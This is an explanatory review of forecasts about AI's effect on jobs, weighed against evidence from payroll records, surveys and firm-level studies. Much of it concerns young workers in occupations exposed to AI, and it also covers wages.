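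Growth might also have slowed long before the new machines arrived. *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), by Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared recent employment with older trends in occupations that writers on automation often give as examples. Handel found little sign that job losses had sped up. Together, the two studies are evidence against reading the 47 percent as a forecast of imminent unemployment. They are weaker evidence about Frey and Osborne's actual claim, which covers a decade or two from 2013, because that period isn't over.

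### Driving and mathematics

Frey and Osborne put drivers in their first wave of automation and scientists, including mathematicians, in the low-risk group. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to be able to drive trucks about 32 years before they could do mathematical research. By the end of 2026, machines were doing both kinds of work.

Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). By Waymo's own analysis, they are involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. Long-distance trucks do most of their driving on freeways, so success with city taxis doesn't show whether the 2027 forecast for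 trucks is right.

Almost everyone was too cautious in forecasting AI's progress in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most, had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

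The forecasters judged difficulty largely by how hard people find the work. A better guide would have been how easily a machine can practice the work and someone can check the result, which is the idea behind Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index of learnable tasks. A computer can check a formal proof, and a failed attempt harms nobody. A self-driving car has to handle rare events on public roads, where a failure can kill someone, and it needs a regulator's permission to operate.

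Neither case is much evidence about jobs yet. If a full-time taxi driver gives 100 rides a week, half a million driverless rides a week replace the work of about 5,000 drivers, or fewer if some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. In 2017 Grace and colleagues wrote that self-driving technology might replace millions of driving jobs over the coming decade. Still, carrying passengers is most of a taxi driver's job, so each driverless ride comes close to replacing one ride's worth of a driver's work.

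Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job. Universities also pay mathematicians to teach, supervise students and decide which problems are worth attention. Even so, in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), about 70 percent of the 268 graduate students and postdocs surveyed said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had recently fallen. The survey measured expectations, which can change who enters a field well before any department cuts a post.

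### Dating automation from tests of work

Forecasters can also test AI on samples of real work, repeat the test as models improve and extend the trend, instead of asking experts for dates. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in mid-2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 models will complete most such tasks at a minimally sufficient quality 88 to 97 percent of the time.

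They also found that AI improved across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow areas. This makes progress easier to foresee, but it also makes it harder to find a clear order in which jobs will be automated. If AI improves at all written tasks together, cost, regulation and demand will have more influence on which occupation changes first.

Results depend heavily on whether AI is tested on well-specified tasks or whole projects. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations, and professionals compare AI's output with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At its launch, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index, which uses whole freelance projects. The best AI agent produced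 acceptable work on 2.5 percent of them. Models have improved a great deal since, so neither score describes AI today, but the two tests were released too close together for progress to explain the gap.

Higher scores don't reliably lead to more use either. OpenAI found a correlation of only 0.34 between gains on GDPval and growth in business usage, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Jobs & economy*. Squaring 0.34 gives about 0.12, so score gains account for about 12 percent of the variation in usage growth.

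The steepest trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that trend continued, models would reach a month of full-time work, about 160 hours, after 2.6 more doublings. That would take a little over nine months, until around the end of summer 2027.

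That would date the automation of a job only if several other things were true:

- **The tasks resemble the job.** METR's are largely software tasks, and its 27-hour figure comes from ones with checkable answers. A manager's month contains few of those.
- **The success rate is high enough.** Half the time is no use to most employers. Todd reports that the horizon for 80 percent success reached three hours only in April 2026. Errors also add up. If a job needs ten steps in a row, failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the 88 to 97 percent that Mertens and colleagues project for 2030 gives a flawless run only 28 to 74 percent of the time.
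- **The whole arrangement is cheaper than the worker.** The cost includes someone to check the output, which may take nearly as long as doing the work.
- **An employer may hand the work over.** Someone has to be liable for mistakes, and in medicine or law someone usually needs a license.

The trend itself also has to continue, though recent forecasters have more often lost by betting against it.

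### How the forecasters did

Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The general public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

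Forecasts over a single year look better. When Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored predictions for 2025, the median for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the forecasters were 20 points too low. Longer forecasts have gone wrong faster. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) is a project that surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month. Its median expert expected AI to reach 33 percent on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, and a model got there soon after the survey closed, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports. (The questions on that test change, so later scores could be lower.)

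The record on employment is nearly the reverse. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on jobs by now. Bold predictions about particular jobs have tended to be too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed both AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, which came due in 2021, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

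### What economists and employers expect now

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public what they expected overall, and then what they would expect if AI progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals, customer service agents and clerical workers.

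On average, the economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61 percent chance. Even so, the median respondent in every group expected labor force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, to fall only slightly by 2030, and an aging population could account for that fall. In the rapid scenario, experts expected participation to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or some 10 million lost jobs. That is a big change, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a much faster one in 2025, saying that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years.

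Employers expect AI to have even less net effect on jobs. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026) draws on more than 1,500 large employers with over 24 million workers. They expect economic, demographic and technological trends to create 217 million jobs worldwide by 2032 and displace 128 million, a net gain of 89 million. AI accounts for 0.4 million of that expected gain, creating about 19 million jobs and displacing about 18 million, according to 中财网's *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026). Because AI's net gain is so small relative to these totals, it would become a net loss of about 1.4 million if AI displaced just 10 percent more jobs than employers expect.

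The employers' list of shrinking jobs is more informative than the total. Employers expect the largest losses among cashiers, stock clerks and administrative assistants, with telemarketers among the fastest to decline, much as Frey and Osborne would have predicted. But web developers and software testers are now on the list too. Employers expect the biggest gains among farm workers, construction trades and nurses. Moving between the two groups may be hard, since 44 percent of the roles most similar to a declining one are also expected to decline. Large employers know their own hiring plans, but they have no special insight into what AI will be able to do in 2032 or into competitors that don't exist yet.

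Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect highly capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they disagree about when such AI will arrive. This makes the good record of employment forecasts less reassuring. Someone who expected little job loss because they thought AI would improve slowly has been right about jobs so far, even though their assumption about AI was wrong.

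## Employment and wages since AI came into use

Most studies of AI's effect on jobs so far use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups changed over the same period. Some split occupations into more and less exposed groups, often with Eloundou and colleagues' scores, and look at how each group did before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Others compare firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. If employment falls by 3 percent in the exposed group and grows by 5 percent in the other, the estimated effect is −3 − 5 = −8 percentage points.

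Those 8 points measure AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have moved together. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers check whether the groups moved together before it arrived. This is a strong assumption here because exposed workers are mostly educated people with desk jobs, and the pandemic, remote work and rising interest rates affected them differently from cooks and builders.

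The comparison can also mislead in other ways. If ten young people become electricians instead of programmers, the exposed group loses ten workers and the other group gains ten, so the gap grows by twenty although nobody is out of work. And if AI reduced employment equally in both groups, the comparison would show no effect.

### Exposure measured from use

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic proposed a measure called observed exposure, which reflects what people already use AI for. A task counts only if a language model could in theory help a worker do it twice as fast and if people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for it often enough at work. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which Claude helps a person gets half. The measure then averages across an occupation's tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. If workers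 spend 40 percent of their time on tasks that Claude does for people and 20 percent on tasks it helps with, the occupation's observed exposure is 40 + 20/2 = 50 percent.

Observed exposure is much lower than rated exposure. Language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covers only 33 percent. Authorizing drug refills is rated fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude doing it. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers score 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers, score zero. The measure misses tasks that people do mainly with other companies' models.

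Observed exposure also agrees slightly with official forecasts. For each 10-point increase in observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less job growth from 2024 to 2034, while rated exposure alone shows no such link. This is weak support, because the Bureau's past forecasts did little better than extending existing trends.

Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear difference in how unemployment had changed since late 2022 between the most exposed quarter of workers and those with an exposure score of zero. Their method could detect a gap of about one percentage point, so it would catch a doubling of unemployment among exposed workers from 3 to 6 percent but could miss a small rise. They also found that people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022. That result was barely statistically significant, and older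 workers showed no such drop.

Yale's Budget Lab tracks the mix of occupations across the whole workforce, reasoning that any important restructuring would change it. Its October 2025 assessment found nothing remarkable, according to Massenkoff and McCrory. A measure this broad can easily miss changes in a small group, such as people just starting their careers.

### Young workers in US payroll records

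The largest body of evidence about that group comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month.

The sample shows no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in it grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).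 This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment hardly affects the total.

Firms reduced young people's employment mainly by hiring fewer of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and this drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. If firms were replacing young employees with AI, more of those employees would probably be leaving.

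Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records to separate occupations in which people hand tasks over to Claude (automated use) from those in which they work with it. When two occupations were one standard deviation apart in automated use, a typical difference, employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower in the occupation with more automated use. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those over 40. In occupations where people worked with Claude more, employment growth was not similarly lower for young workers, and it was slightly faster for workers over 40.

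Young workers' employment fell in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed fifth, even when the researchers left out technology firms or computer occupations, or adjusted for how suitable occupations are for remote work. Adjusting for education shrank the relative fall from 18 percentage points to 9, and the evidence that the smaller figure differs from zero is weak.

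It isn't clear whether the 18-point estimate or the one adjusted for education is better. Something else, such as lost learning during the pandemic, may have hurt the market for graduates, in which case the 18-point estimate overstates AI's effect. But AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, and adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's effect. These possibilities are hard to separate in the data because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates.

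The ADP sample may not represent the country either. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey's figure could easily be zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the difference. Young people may also have found exposed jobs at new or small firms, which the ADP sample mostly leaves out.

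Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap, or any particular share of it.

### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, think the decline began too early for AI to have caused it. They call it implausible that the decline started as soon as ChatGPT came out (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026). They put the turning point months before that release and blame interest rates, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023.

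Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from other data in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits. In the most exposed groups, this chance began rising in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. When they let the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate, exposure explained almost nothing more about the period after ChatGPT. Without that step, the same data appear to show a large effect of AI.

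A study of more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles found that the graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had, months before ChatGPT was released. But these classes also got fewer of the best-paid jobs, so the decline wasn't specific to exposed work.

The Stanford group had already replied to the interest-rate argument in February, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They pointed out that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves their 18-point estimate almost unchanged. However, their sensitivity measure is based on the years before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt office work.

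In the same reply they conceded part of the timing argument. When they adjusted for each firm's overall changes in employment, the decline among exposed young workers became significant only in 2024, and they attributed at least some of the earlier decline to other causes. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that such estimates depend more on details of the method now that they have improved how they process the data.

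A return to normal after the pandemic explains only part of the fall. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the others by mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since. By November 2022 they were back near their 2018 and 2019 level, so the remaining 17 points are a new loss. The gap also kept widening after interest rates peaked and began to fall, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

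The unemployment claims data that Frank and colleagues used are also a poor test of the Stanford result. A graduate whom nobody hires usually hasn't lost a job, so can't claim benefits, and a fall in hiring could therefore leave the claims data almost unchanged. Their interest-rate result is also open to doubt because rates rose and stayed high in the same years that AI spread, so a statistical model can easily attribute the effects of one to the other.

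Government employment records partly support both sides. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, compared industries within each state and found that employers in those most exposed to AI hired fewer people aged 22 to 24 immediately after ChatGPT's release. Over the next ten quarters, employment in this age group fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth. Interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. But Iscenko and Curto Millet find an immediate drop suspicious, because few firms could have reorganized around a chatbot within weeks.

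The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for part of the problem young workers face. When firms neither hire nor fire much, people who already have jobs are fairly safe and new entrants suffer first. This explains why the young do worse than the old, but it less easily explains why the young do worse in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

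AI is a more plausible cause of the decline since 2024 than of the one in 2022 and 2023. During the later decline, models were better, more firms used them, and the most popular alternative explanations applied less.

### Graduates without the job they trained for

If AI were keeping graduates from finding any work, their unemployment rate should have risen by the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years, because graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

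Unemployment among recent graduates showed no significant rise, either on its own or compared with that of older graduates and of young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

This is compatible with the Stanford result, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop is not unemployed. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) gives some evidence that this is happening. It scores each college major by the AI exposure of the occupations its graduates usually enter. According to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper, initial employment for new graduates of the most exposed majors fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because these graduates moved into lower-paying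 sectors.

### Firms that adopted AI

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), published by Denmark's central bank, compares firms instead of occupations, which comes closer to observing actual AI use. It links an official survey of firms' technology to a register of every wage payment in Denmark. The study identifies firms that first reported using AI in 2023, projects each firm's employment from its path in 2021 and 2022, and measures how far employment later differed from that projection, compared with non-adopters in the same industry.

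By late 2025, employment at firms that had adopted AI was about 11 percent further below its projected path than employment at non-adopters. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time workers, which fell about 15 percent behind. These smaller adopters hired less but did not lay off more people. Across all adopters, employment in AI-exposed occupations was about 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other occupations. Large adopters also moved away from exposed occupations, but their total employment stayed on trend.

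Bonin and colleagues don't claim AI caused these differences. A firm that plans to stay small might adopt AI as part of the same plan, and about half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable. Projecting employment to 2025 from two years of pandemic and recovery is also risky, although both groups of firms followed their projected paths closely until 2023.

The shrinking firms employ too few people to affect Danish employment as a whole. Employment fell in exposed industries, but only about a quarter of that pattern comes from adopters shrinking more than their peers. The rest arises because exposed industries contain more shrinking firms of every kind, including firms that don't use AI. Most of the American studies measure exposure, not adoption, so the gap they find between exposed and unexposed work could be much larger than the part that adopting firms account for. The Danish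 share may not apply to the United States, though, and AI can also affect firms that don't use it, for example by helping their competitors.

### Pay

So far, employers seem to have adjusted hiring more than pay. The Danish study finds no effect on wages at firms that adopted AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI.

When hiring falls, average pay can hide a change in wages, because the workers who remain have more experience and earn more. The Stanford group looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Pay for stayers grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages, while starting pay for young workers was not obviously related to exposure. Employers may be slow to cut wages. AI may also be taking over expert tasks in some jobs and inexpert ones in others, so that the opposite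 effects on pay that Autor and Thompson describe cancel out. The data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Even when pay within jobs is stable, people who fail to get those jobs can earn less, which partly explains the 13 percent fall in earnings among graduates of exposed majors. Frank and colleagues also find that exposed first jobs used to pay better than others, and that about 70 percent of this premium disappeared after ChatGPT's release. But the salary figures are estimates from a commercial model that uses details such as job title, employer and location, so the finding is weaker evidence than payroll data.

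*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), published by the investment firm Apollo Global Management, reports a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023 and no effect on employment. The decline reaches 24.3 percent for service workers, and there is no significant effect for top earners. The estimate depends on occupational wages being comparable from 2015 to 2025, but the government revised its list of occupations during that period. Low-wage pay also rose unusually fast after the pandemic, so slower growth after 2023 could be the end of that surge. The estimate therefore deserves much less weight than the payroll studies.

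Labor's share of US income, the part that workers receive as pay and benefits, has also been falling, but the decline began decades before ChatGPT. Displacement by AI would push the share down further, but so would anything else that makes profits grow faster than pay. A single national figure has no comparison group, and the studies of jobs and wages don't measure profits, so neither can show whether AI has added to the fall.

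### Which workers are affected first

Rankings of occupations leave out workers' ages, though differences by age may be the clearest pattern in these data. Software developers aged 23 and 45 have the same exposure score but have fared very differently in the job market. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Young workers have mostly codified knowledge. Their employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on it, though this link is no longer significant after adjusting for education.

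Experience may protect workers less in occupations with few college graduates. In those occupations, workers more exposed to AI have fallen behind less exposed ones up to the age of 30, a somewhat higher age than in other occupations.

Among occupations with the same exposure score, the data so far suggest that young workers will lose jobs mainly where people hand tasks over to AI, rather than where they use it to help them do the work themselves.

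Exposure is still some guide to the order between occupations, though there are many exceptions. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of young workers rose in about 30 percent of the most exposed fifth of occupations and about 60 percent of the least exposed fifth. It did not rise in the other 40 percent or so of the least exposed fifth, even though AI can barely help with those occupations.
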